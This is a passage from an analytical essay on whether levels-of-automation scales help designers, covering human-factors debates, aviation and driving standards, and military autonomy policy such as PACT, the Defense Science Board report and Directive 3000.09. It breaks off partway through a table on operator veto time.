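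Design B isn't necessarily better. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as bad as too little, and tell designers to aim for enough of each quality to support the relationships they have chosen. An operator who studies the map may take longer to approve each strip, and the hiker may not survive the delay. But the example shows that the level leaves out a difference that could plausibly affect the search. It would take experiments to find out whether it affects real searches, and by how much.

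### The case for still saying who does what

In 2018, the human-factors researcher John Lee contrasted a "who does what" view of automation with a "how to work together" view, as Seppelt and colleagues report. On the first view, an analyst divides the driving between one driver and one automated system, such as a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. On the second, the analyst studies a network that also includes the car's other automated systems, other road users, and people or automation outside the car. In such a network, a fault can arise between two parts even when each does its own job properly.

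The two views are easier to combine than they seem. Interdependence analysis starts with an ordinary breakdown of the task, and the analyst has to name a performer for each step before asking who can support whom. People working with a machine also have to be told what their job is. Seppelt and colleagues criticised the six SAE levels for dividing up the task, but their own proposal, to tell consumers whether they are "driving" or "riding", is a scale with two levels.

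Even the control system that Johnson and colleagues designed by their own method relied on a division of work that Fitts would have recognised. It let a remote operator work with a simulated robot that had to pick up a hose. The operator located the hose, because people did this more reliably than any software the team thought it could write. The robot kept its own balance, because a link delay of at least half a second left the operator little to contribute. The method added more when neither party was reliable. For example, the team let either one try to position the robot's hand and gave each a way to help the other.

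Endsley replies to the critics that the level alone should not be expected to explain how well a person and a machine work together. In her 2017 model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level is one design choice among several. Designers also choose whether the division of work changes during the task, how detailed the person's instructions have to be, and how the interface presents information. These choices, together with the machine's reliability, affect the person's attention, workload, engagement and trust, which in turn affect situation awareness and the ability to step in. The model therefore allows two drones at the same level to produce different results because their interfaces differ.

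This is a good defence of levels as experimental variables, but making it means accepting most of what the critics say about levels used alone. The model does not justify reporting only "level 5", because the level is just one of its many variables. With so many variables, the model can also fit almost any result unless its users make their predictions in advance.

### What the critics have tested

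The best-known evidence for interdependence analysis comes from a 2013 robotics competition in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had teams remotely operate a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. Twenty-six teams qualified, and the one that included Johnson and colleagues won with 52 of a possible 60 points. The runner-up scored 39.

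The thirteen-point margin, though wide, does not establish that the design method won the competition, because the competition did not control for differences in the teams' programmers, operators and walking software. The winners had also put a large effort into making the robot walk reliably, and a good team might have won with any method. Johnson and colleagues write that a creative designer could have developed the same features without their method.

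The development process is more informative. The team first automated the grasping and lifting of the hose with a script, a recorded sequence of actions that the robot played back. The script often failed, partly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then had the script run one step at a time and showed the operator each action before it happened. This still wasn't enough, because an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abandon the script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

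In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 scripts and let only half of them run without intervention. Eight scripts did not achieve their purpose, and the team recovered each time. The operator gave nearly all commands to the robot's arms by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The team had also kept a way to control each joint separately, which it used for about one command in a hundred. The team reported that it would have failed three of the five runs without this joint control.

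These changes followed the three requirements closely, and the results improved. But the team reports no success rates for the earlier versions, and practice may have helped. The changes also affected the level of automation, because an operator who can stop or alter a script has something like a veto, which she lacks when the script runs to the end by itself. A defender of levels could claim the same improvement as evidence in favor of a lower level.

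Cooke describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues that bears on directability. Teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. One member was supposedly an autonomous system but was actually a person working for the experimenters, who made deliberate errors such as misunderstanding a request. At other times, part of the display stopped showing location information. The two real participants worked around the display failures by passing each other what they needed. When the teammate made errors, they could only repeat their request, and many gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some blamed themselves because they assumed an artificial intelligence must know the task better than they did.

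The experiment compared two kinds of failure, not teammates that were easier or harder to direct. The result looks like what happens when people cannot redirect a machine that has gone wrong, but a misunderstood request may simply be harder to work around than a blank display.

The evidence for observability is somewhat better. A research review summarised by NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication, found that transparency was important in helping operators understand how automation worked. Fixed levels of automation, by contrast, often had no significant effect on workload or situation awareness, although most of the studies had not measured awareness. But understanding a machine doesn't guarantee performing well with it, and the few studies in the 2014 meta-analysis gave no sign that clear displays reduced the harm from failures. Jessica Johnson's 2025 review of adaptive automation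 doesn't settle the matter either, because changing who does what during a task is still a form of allocation.

The critics do not yet meet the standards they set for others. Dekker and Hollnagel asked for concepts that break down into measurable parts and that evidence can refute. Interdependence analysis has named parts, but it requires designers to provide "sufficient" observability, predictability and directability. If a team fails, an analyst can always say afterwards that one of them was insufficient, which is the same circular reasoning that Flach found in complacency as an explanation. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues complained that levels leave a designer no option but to build something, try it and compare. Yet their team built three versions of the hose script and learned by trying them that the first two were inadequate. They maintain that interdependence "affords a great deal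 of predictive power", but they used the table to explain the script's failures after the fact.

They could answer that the objection to levels holds whether or not the alternative succeeds. That is correct for the claim about description, since the two search drones differ in ways that the level leaves out. But their advice to designers is a claim about results, so it does depend on whether the alternative works.

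Researchers could test four versions of the search drone, combining two levels of automation with two interfaces. At one level, the drone would wait for approval before flying each strip, and at the other it would fly the strip unless the operator vetoed it. Each level would be tested with the sparse display and controls of Design A and again with the fuller ones of Design B. Before the trials, analysts would write down which failures they expected from each version, such as the unsearched wood. If operators found more hikers with the fuller interface at both levels, and the level itself made little difference, the critics would have the evidence they lack. If the level made the same difference with either interface, knowing the level would be useful even without the rest of the analysis. If the veto proved dangerous only with the sparse interface, neither the level nor the interface alone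 would predict the outcome, and a designer would have to specify both.

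## Whether the scales help designers and operators

Engineers deciding now how much of a control room to automate can't wait for such a test. In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to research on people and automation, including whether levels help with these decisions. David Kaber, who had built one of the ten-level scales with Endsley, wrote the opening article, and other specialists replied to it.

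### Kaber's case for finer levels

The scales are based on the assumption that people respond to each level in a certain way, for example by losing track of a task once the machine makes the decisions. Kaber conceded to the critics that experiments do not show these responses consistently. He also accepted that models of how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. If researchers cannot connect the descriptions to observed performance, he wrote, the descriptions "have little import in terms of systems design".

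Kaber still wanted to keep the levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, his reasons were that levels are convenient and that human-factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Existing scales define a level by how it divides work between people and machines. He proposed making them more descriptive by adding an account of how well people had performed at each level, how hard they had worked and how much they had understood, both in normal conditions and when something went wrong. A designer could then look up a proposed arrangement and find its likely effects.

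Kaber used the SAE driving levels as an example. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a summary of the journal issue, Kaber's version of level 3 involves the driver more than SAE's does, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system, and stepping in.

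Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would make the predictions more accurate. They quoted Price's 1985 warning that the data for such predictions "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Finer levels need even more data. If each of the four stages could be at any of three levels, a single control room could have 81 arrangements. Testing each one in normal operation and with one kind of failure would take 162 sets of trials, whereas the nuclear experiment covered four levels.

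Most of those 81 arrangements would make no sense, and Kaber later advised designers to start with an ordinary scale to pick out the feasible ones. That would reduce the testing, but engineers would still need to know whether results from one control room apply in another.

Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that additional facts can't fix a faulty concept. They quote a 1963 paper by Jordan, who argued that when hard work leaves a discipline at a dead end, its concepts are probably at fault. They joke that levels are still in "a 65-year old infancy", which is a little unfair because they count from Fitts's list of 1951, and the levels themselves were only 40 years old. They accept, however, that the 2014 meta-analysis supports useful predictions for simple work.

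They also reject the argument that researchers should keep levels until there is a replacement. Whether an engineer should drop levels too depends on what the engineer would do without them. An engineer who would otherwise automate everything the technology allows might benefit from even a rough warning that operators get out of practice, but one who would build a prototype and watch operators use it would probably learn more from that than from levels.

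Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to work from prototypes and experiments, and their own design work suggests why. When they helped plan how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with one program that coordinates them, and whether one operator should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should share that job. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

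### How much the other replies defend

Wickens defended the degree of automation as a design tool in his reply. In his 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, he simplified its four stages to two, working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it. His example is an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the first stage, low automation displays all nearby aircraft, and high automation displays only the most threatening one. At the second stage, low automation offers the pilot a choice, such as climbing or turning left, and high automation makes the decision and sometimes carries it out.

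A designer can learn this scheme in a minute, and it draws attention to what might happen if the aid orders the wrong manoeuvre. But the designer would need an experiment with that aid to find out how often pilots will obey a wrong order.

Endsley kept levels as one variable in the wider model described earlier. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), which set out this model, also described an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators are less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over. Greater reliability therefore makes failures rarer but harder to handle. A level doesn't specify reliability, so an autopilot that fails every week and one that fails every ten years could be at the same level, even though the second autopilot's pilots would be much less prepared for a failure.

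Sheridan doubted that anyone could turn the division of work into a science. EE World quotes him as saying that this "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". On this question he is closer to Jamieson and Skraaning than to Kaber.

In 2019, Kaber assigned the methods from the journal issue to phases of a project. He put ordinary levels in the concept phase, when engineers are still deciding what to build, and his descriptive levels in the detailed design phase. He recommended other methods, including interdependence analysis, for testing prototypes. Levels are used again only once the system is in service, when engineers can add its results to the descriptive levels for later designs.

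Jamieson and Skraaning had written that engineers who apply a scale may find that it is not useful beyond conceptual design. The two sides therefore largely agree that levels are little help once there is a prototype to test, but they disagree about how much levels help before that.

### Airlines and drilling engineers

Airlines have tried using levels of automation as rules for pilots. A working group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers asked airlines about their automation policies for a 2013 report to the FAA, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. Several airlines had started with a rigid hierarchy of levels, but after using it in training and on flights, several concluded that no such hierarchy existed.

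The reason was that pilots can select a cockpit's automated features separately. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle controls engine power, the flight director displays steering guidance, and the flight management system works out the route. If each were either on or off, there would be 16 combinations. One pilot might steer by hand with the autothrottle on, while another uses the autopilot and moves the throttles by hand. As with the two surveillance drones, neither arrangement is more automated overall. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whichever combination suited the situation.

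A simple hierarchy can lead to poor advice for pilots who are confused about what the automation is doing. Some policies called for them to turn it all off and fly by hand until they understood the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple, because on some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic thrust on, so that the pilots don't have to control thrust as well.

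Observations of ordinary flights also suggest that pilots need to move between combinations. Air traffic controllers often change a route after the crew has programmed it, and one airline told the group that only one flight in ten went as planned. At another airline, observers gave high ratings to crews who responded to such changes by stepping in and using various modes. Many crews let the automation follow its own calculations. Yet some airlines required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances.

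The working group's evidence on policies came mainly from interviews. The group did not count the airlines that had abandoned levels or compare their error rates before and after. The report therefore shows that airlines found fixed levels hard to apply, but not that flights became safer without them. The group also thought no single policy would be best for every airline.

The FAA's guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), treats automated systems and hand flying as tools that pilots can combine. It recommends that policies focus on the aircraft's path, because a policy that covers only automation can wrongly shift responsibility for that path from the pilots to the machine.

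The FAA has not given up categories altogether. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four, which apply to individual tasks and not to a whole aircraft:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot watch it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | Not while it is operating | Yes |
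| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

The FAA intends to use these categories to group the requirements for equipment and pilots. Three years earlier, Kaliardos, who worked at the FAA, had objected to using categories of automation to set requirements. The new categories avoid some of the problems with this approach because they concern one task at a time and indicate whether the pilot has to watch and whether the pilot can take over, both of which matter for training. They still don't describe the whole aircraft. The FAA warns that all the automated tasks together may be too complex for a pilot to predict what the systems will do in time to intervene.

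Drilling engineers seem to have been harsher about levels, but the evidence comes from one person's account. Jamieson attended a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, reported that a technical group had considered levels over five or six meetings. Chapman had reviewed both Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Endsley and Kaber's. When he asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, nobody said yes. He then confirmed to Jamieson that the group did not consider levels "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

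Five or six meetings suggest a serious attempt. But Jamieson is a critic of levels, and he and Skraaning do not explain what the group had tried to do with them. The people in the room may have been silent because they had tried levels and failed, or because they had never used them.

### The driving levels as a standard

SAE published its levels of driving automation as a standard, and the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted the categories. Kaber cited the standard as evidence that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that it was a simplified scheme that interested parties had agreed on, and that the agreement left things out.

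The 2016 edition of SAE J3016, the scale for driving automation, excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian and a car that can't may therefore both be at level 0. The level is thus a poor guide for a buyer who wants to know how much the car will do in an emergency.

The main criticism concerns level 2, at which the driver supervises the car. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) opens with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018. Tesla blamed him for not paying attention. Canellas and Haga argue that such accidents were foreseeable, because level 2 gives the car whatever engineers can automate and leaves the rest to the driver, who has to take over immediately when the automation is no longer suitable. People are bad at monitoring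 for long periods, and a driver who doesn't know how the system works may not recognise when it is reaching its limits.

They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose teammate has all the instructions. The teammate may stop at any moment without notice, and the other person must then finish the job and take the blame if it goes wrong.

This is a strong argument against the arrangement, but it doesn't show that the scale caused the accidents. A car that steers while its driver watches would be just as hard to supervise if SAE had never given the arrangement a number. Canellas and Haga present no evidence that manufacturers built such cars because the standard described them.

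Critics have a better case against the way regulators use the levels. SAE states that its scale "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". But level 2 was then the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation, so a car's level affected how closely regulators examined it. Manufacturers also had considerable influence over the level, because the standard bases it on what they intend a feature to do, not on a measurement.

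Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan, too, thought NHTSA's categories did not suit their context. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) worked out the best design for the request that tells a level 3 driver to take over. They argued that a car with this design does not fit the simple label "conditional driving automation". They concluded that the definition of level 3 was incomplete and that the SAE scale lacked at least one important level.

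SAE argues that the levels help people communicate clearly, and the argument has some merit. Vasta and Biondi could hardly have pooled 41 studies of partially automated driving if researchers had no common term for it. An insurer or a court can also use the difference between levels 2 and 3 to determine whether the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The levels can serve these purposes without predicting whether the driver will actually watch. In September 2025 the FAA still cited the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard as one of several proposals for levels of automation.

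### Whether a better display removes the trade-off

The defenders' strongest practical suggestion is automation transparency, which the levels leave out. A transparent design shows a person what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Wickens also counts a clear display of the raw data the automation works from. He thinks transparency might keep the benefits of a high degree of automation and reduce the harm when it fails, a possibility he calls a "free lunch".

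He starts from two explanations for why people handle automation failures badly. One is the generation effect, which the 2014 team had also proposed. If that is the cause, the remedy would be to let people choose more of the actions themselves, but this would give up some of the benefit of automation. The other explanation is that people can't see what the automation is doing. In that case, a better display could help them without reducing the automation.

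Wickens supports this with research by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, which combined two experiments on air traffic control. The 48 participants, who all had some experience of the work, had to keep aircraft safely apart. Software recommended manoeuvres, such as a climb, which they could accept or reject. An ordinary radar screen shows the traffic from above. Half the participants also had a vertical display, which showed the aircraft from the side, with their heights and the recommended path.

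The software gave good advice for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would solve one conflict but bring the aircraft too close to another. In this part of the experiment, one recommendation in six was wrong, a reliability of 83 per cent. The main measure was the percentage of conflicts that participants resolved, especially at the first wrong recommendation, when they had no reason to expect one. The experimenters also tested situation awareness with questions about details such as the relative altitude of a particular flight.

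While the advice was right, participants did much better with the software than without it. Their success rate fell sharply the first time the advice was wrong, but much less for those with the vertical display. The display also slightly improved routine performance, and it improved situation awareness in every condition. Wickens plots the success rates but does not give exact figures or significance tests.

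With 24 people in each group and one first failure per person, chance could produce quite a large difference. For example, if 14 people in one group and 21 in the other had avoided the conflict, the difference would only just be statistically significant.

The vertical display may also have helped because it gave people a view of the traffic that the radar screen lacked. This benefit has little to do with automation, since controllers might find the view useful even if they chose every manoeuvre themselves. To separate it from the effect of the automation, the experimenters would need a group that had the vertical display but no recommendations.

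Wickens also acknowledges that the experiment tested failures only of software that recommended actions, not of software that merely warned of conflicts. It therefore could not show whether the display removed the extra harm that comes with a higher degree of automation. He writes that the full experiment "remains to be done".

The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that showing people the data is enough. Most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. They had to compare several readings to find the error, whereas the vertical display showed the aircraft and the recommended path in one picture. Transparency may therefore depend more on how easily a busy person can see from a display that the advice is wrong than on how much information the display contains.

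## How armed forces adopted and questioned autonomy levels

A fighter pilot may have even less time than an air traffic controller to judge whether a machine's advice is wrong, and may be in no condition to do so. Military researchers therefore had a practical reason to decide in advance what the machine could do alone. They also had an early connection with the scales, since the US Office of Naval Research funded Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report.

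### A pilot's contracts with the aircraft

The Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year British Ministry of Defence research project on helping fast-jet pilots, produced a scale called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks). Taylor, Brown and Dickson presented the scale at a NATO symposium in 2002, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*. Researchers had earlier proposed a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft if the pilot blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way was up. Aircrew accepted the idea only guardedly, and overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". Under PACT, the pilot agrees beforehand what the computer may do.

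| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot authorises |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything, since the pilot does the task |
| 1, At call | Gives advice if asked | The request for advice, and any action |
| 2, Advisory | Gives advice unasked | Whether to accept the advice |
| 3, In support | Gives advice, and acts if the pilot agrees | The advice and the action |
| 4, Direct support | Announces an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Nothing at the time, but the pilot can revoke the action |
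| 5, Automatic | Does the task | Nothing at the time, but the pilot can interrupt |

PACT takes its names for levels 1 to 4 from army terms for one unit's support of another, which its designers hoped military users would find familiar. It leaves out most of the ten-level list's distinctions about how many options the computer offers and what it reports afterwards. The level numbers also don't correspond, since a computer at level 5 on the 2000 list waits for approval, while one at PACT level 5 does not.

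The pilot makes a separate "contract" for each task, usually before the flight. One contract in the project's demonstration covered the release of chaff, material that confuses enemy radar. The computer normally released it at level 5, but if less than 30 per cent of the chaff remained, the level could drop only to 4, 2 or 0. At level 3 a pilot authorises one action when it is needed, whereas a pilot who accepts the chaff contract authorises a rule that covers many later actions. The rule also sets out when the computer has to hand back the decision.

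The level could also change in response to the pilot's condition. Software estimated this from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls, and compared it with what the aircraft was doing. Taylor and colleagues worked out what should happen when a pilot becomes disoriented:

- If the pilot is unaware of the problem, the system that prevents collisions with the ground goes from level 2 to level 3.
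- If the pilot is aware of it and struggling, that system goes from level 3 to level 4.
- If the pilot cannot overcome it, the controls for recovering the aircraft go to level 4 too.

Level 4 suits an unconscious pilot because the pilot can't revoke the recovery, so it works exactly as level 5 would.

The first case is harder to explain, because Taylor and colleagues call unnoticed disorientation the most dangerous kind, yet at level 3 the computer can't pull up without the pilot's agreement. They preferred to keep the pilot involved because automation can be unpredictable, pilots may be slow to take back control, and their skills fade. But a pilot who doesn't know anything is wrong may ignore the warning.

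In a March 2001 demonstration, the project showed that the parts could work together. It presented its scheme for disorientation only as a storyboard walkthrough, which gives no evidence that pilots would fly more safely. Taylor and colleagues cite American figures attributing about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000 to disorientation, with 60 deaths and losses of more than $1.4 billion. They write that the system could avoid all of these deaths and losses if it prevented disorientation, so the figures are an upper limit on the benefit, not an estimate of it.

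Scales for unmanned vehicles, such as the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels and the American ALFUS framework, grade the machine's capability or the difficulty of its mission as well as human involvement.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

By 2012 the American services were using autonomy levels to plan which machines to build. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to stop. The Pentagon had asked the task force to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively, and it concluded that the services used too little. Many drones, for example, lacked proven software for automatic take-off, landing and route planning. The task force objected to levels because it thought they were getting in the way of useful automation, not because it wanted tighter human control.

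The board's main complaint was that planners had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners had turned them into a series of milestones, with one level for a vehicle's whole mission and each level harder to build than the one below. Like Miller, the board pointed out that different parts of a mission can be divided differently between person and computer. Some parts run at the same time, so a vehicle can be at two levels at once.

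The board also thought the ladder directed money towards whatever a computer could be made to do, rather than towards what people and computers could achieve together. In its view, this produced brittle designs, which work in expected conditions but break down outside them, so the services needed more staff to compensate. Different services, and even groups within one service, were also spending time and money on rival definitions of autonomy.

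Finally, the board believed that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. It replied that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, because people supervise every system to some degree. This is true only if deciding to fire a weapon counts as supervising it, because some homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

The misreading is a good reason to stop using levels as a ladder, but it is a weak objection to the original scale, because Sheridan and Verplank had limited a level to a single decision and a profile of the four stages already allows one system to have several levels. The claim about brittle designs is more serious because it concerns results. The board says its members saw the services making these investments, but in its case against levels it names no programme that had suffered from using levels as a ladder.

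The board's verdict was not independent of the academic dispute. The co-chairs' briefing on the study, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), lists David Woods among the task force's members. Ten years earlier, Woods and Dekker had argued that how to divide tasks between people and machines was the wrong question.

### What the board proposed instead

Under the board's replacement, which it called a reference framework, designers still explicitly divide mental work between person and computer. But they do so from three points of view, so that they notice how a change in one place affects people elsewhere.

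One of these is the "cognitive echelon", meaning whose decisions the automation supports. The board distinguished three groups:

- **Vehicle and sensor operators.** Software can turn a route into flight movements and keep a camera pointed at a target.
- **Section and team leaders.** Software can suggest plans, watch for failures and coordinate several vehicles.
- **Mission commanders and their staff.** Software can help assign dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. In 2012 staff still did much of this by hand.

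Most automation was then at the bottom, and even there the services had missed chances to use it. Two soldiers often operated a small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The board thought existing software could let one part-time operator run several drones by naming an area and the kind of object to look for. A planner with a scale of levels could have recommended the same change, but might not have asked whether team leaders could use the extra reports.

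The board's second point of view is the mission timeline, which it divided into initiation, implementation and termination. In the first phase, software might plan the route, work out what to do if something goes wrong, and take off. In the second, it might fly the route and watch for events that make the plan obsolete. In the third, it might sort the data, fly home and land. Designers had concentrated on the routine middle of the mission, although a change of target or bad weather might call for a very different division of work. People can use the first phase to set limits on what the software may do later, as PACT's pilots did with their contracts.

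The remaining part consists of five trade-offs. The board compared autonomy to a balloon that can expand a system's capacity but can burst if designers ignore any of the trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | The board's example or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best result in expected conditions, and the ability to cope with surprises | Planners expected 20 drone patrols, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could need 170 people |
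| Plans | Carrying out a plan efficiently, and checking whether it still makes sense | Software may follow a plan after the situation has changed |
| Impact | Concentrating action in one unit, and spreading it across several | A drone on a stealth mission may need to decide more for itself, but coordinating many such drones takes staff |
| Perspectives | A close view, and a wide one | Data from the Predator drone required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of it reached soldiers on foot |
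| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term ones | Letting the Predator take off and land by itself could save 30 per cent of its operating costs |

The Predator figures support Dekker and Woods's view that new machines create new work for people. An automation level would not have shown the need for extra analysts, because it covers only the operator and the drone, not the people who receive the pictures. Some of the other examples fit less well. The 170 people were needed partly because commanders wanted far more surveillance, and automatic landing seems to have more to do with cost than with short-term and long-term goals.

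The framework is also unfinished. The Defense Science Board presented it as a starting point and wrote that balancing the fitness trade-off would require a formal measure of brittleness, which the Board did not supply. The Board reported no comparison between a system designed with the framework and one designed with levels. A programme manager could use the framework as a list of questions, but would find it hard to show that a contractor had failed to meet it.

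The Defense Science Board's next study, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), concentrated on trust, testing and faster adoption. The board wanted people to be able to tell whether a system in use was still operating within its competence, and to act if it wasn't. Testers can work with this requirement, which applies at any level of autonomy.

### Two later reports that kept levels

Mica Endsley, who had built two of the scales used in experiments, was the US Air Force's chief scientist when the service published *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). Unlike the board, *Autonomous Horizons* recommended "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task or a whole vehicle can pass back and forth between an airman and the machine as circumstances change. A level then describes one function at one time. Designers still have to choose the level, but they also have to decide how control will be transferred and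 how the airman will know who has it.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, addressed the subject in *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2021 report for the Air Force. Like Endsley's 2017 model, the report treated the level of automation as one of several design choices. It called for research on when a system should change level and who should trigger the change. Endsley, a leading defender of levels, chaired the committee and so had led both reports that kept them. A leading critic of levels had served on the panel for the report that rejected them.

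The practical disagreement is smaller than the board's language suggests. All three reports reject a single fixed level for a vehicle and recommend varying the division of work by function and phase. The board thought people would keep misusing levels if the services kept them, while Endsley's reports assumed people could use them properly as part of a larger design. Neither side tested its view, though the roadmaps the board described are some evidence for its pessimism.

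### Weapons policy without numbers

An official cannot use the board's framework to determine whether a particular weapon needs special approval. The Pentagon addressed that question in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, four months after the board's report. The version current in early 2026, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has three named categories and no numbered scale.

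| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who chooses individual targets or specific groups of targets | Depends on the weapon; some can't be recalled |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Intervene and stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Possibly nothing |

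The second category is a special case of the third, so two questions mostly determine a weapon's category: whether a person selects the target and, if not, whether a person can stop the weapon. The invented air-defence battery is semi-autonomous if it can fire only at tracks the crew has approved. If it also has a mode in which it fires unless the crew vetoes, it appears to be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do once activated.

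The directive does not make many of the distinctions in the ten-level list. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, provided that an operator has selected the target. A weapon that leaves all of these tasks to its crew can belong to the same category.

A weapon's category affects how it is approved. A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this requirement, as are some supervised ones, such as those that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. Whatever a weapon's category, its design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it when they use force. These levels are not numbered, and what is appropriate depends on the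 weapon and its use.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update, and noted that international talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 categories may already have changed.

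CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons to cover the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The directive classifies weapon systems, but software that links separate sensors and weapons can influence which target is chosen without being part of any one of them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for a more limited update.

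### Official use of levels in 2025 and 2026

American targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, also describes autonomy without numbered levels. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a version approved in April 2026 that the Pentagon has not released. The doctrine contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future ones in which artificial intelligence initiates them "with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's artificial intelligence does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current systems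 and the doctrine's statements about greater autonomy concern future ones.

The new phrase is less precise than the old scale. "Human monitoring" could mean that a person has time to veto an attack (level 6 on the ten-level list) or only learns of it afterwards (level 7). It is also unclear who initiates an attack when software proposes a target and an officer approves it.

In these American documents, neither weapons policy nor targeting doctrine relies on a numbered scale. Engineers in the services or at their contractors may still use one, since a level chosen during design would not normally appear in a policy document.

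Current practice elsewhere is less certain. Britain's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and sets no numbered level. In the same year, China proposed at the UN talks on autonomous weapons to divide them into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and it counted a weapon that nobody can stop once it has started as unacceptable. Both positions predate 2025, and neither rules out numbered levels in technical work. NATO has a standard with five numbered levels for drones, but these "levels of interoperability" grade how much of another unit's drone a control station can operate, from receiving its pictures to launching and landing it, so a drone at the highest level might make no decisions of its own.

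## What a level reveals about a military system's authority

An army might use an automation level to predict how well a crew and its machine will perform, or to record which of them decides. The experiments don't establish whether a level predicts how experts will perform, but it could still be useful as a record of who decides.

If a weapon can't fire until its operator approves, "level 5" describes it correctly, whether or not crews at level 5 shoot more accurately than crews at level 6. The level is like a company's rule that every large cheque needs two signatures. The rule establishes whose consent the bank needs, and it doesn't have to predict the company's profits to do that.

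But the second signatory may sign the cheques without reading them. Every cheque still has two signatures, and both people have nominal authority, but only the first has effective authority over the money. Someone who read an accurate record of the rule could wrongly conclude that two people had considered each payment.

Some performance experiments provide evidence about effective authority because they measure how often people stop a machine that is wrong. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, for example, many students accepted an aid's wrong diagnosis, although they all had the authority to reject it.

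### Three systems with a veto

Suppose three hypothetical weapon systems are all at level 6 for selecting a target. Each announces an attack and carries it out unless its one operator vetoes it. The operator must also attend to a radio and other displays, which leaves her 48 seconds of each minute for the system's recommendations. She needs 20 seconds to check one recommendation properly.

The attention she can give each decision is limited by the veto window and by the number of recommendations that compete for her time:

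attention per decision = the smaller of the veto window and (48 seconds ÷ recommendations per minute)

| System | Veto window | Recommendations | Most attention per decision | Share she can check properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | 10 seconds | One every ten minutes | 10 seconds | None |
| Group of drones that attacks vehicles | 120 seconds | 12 a minute | 4 seconds | One in five |
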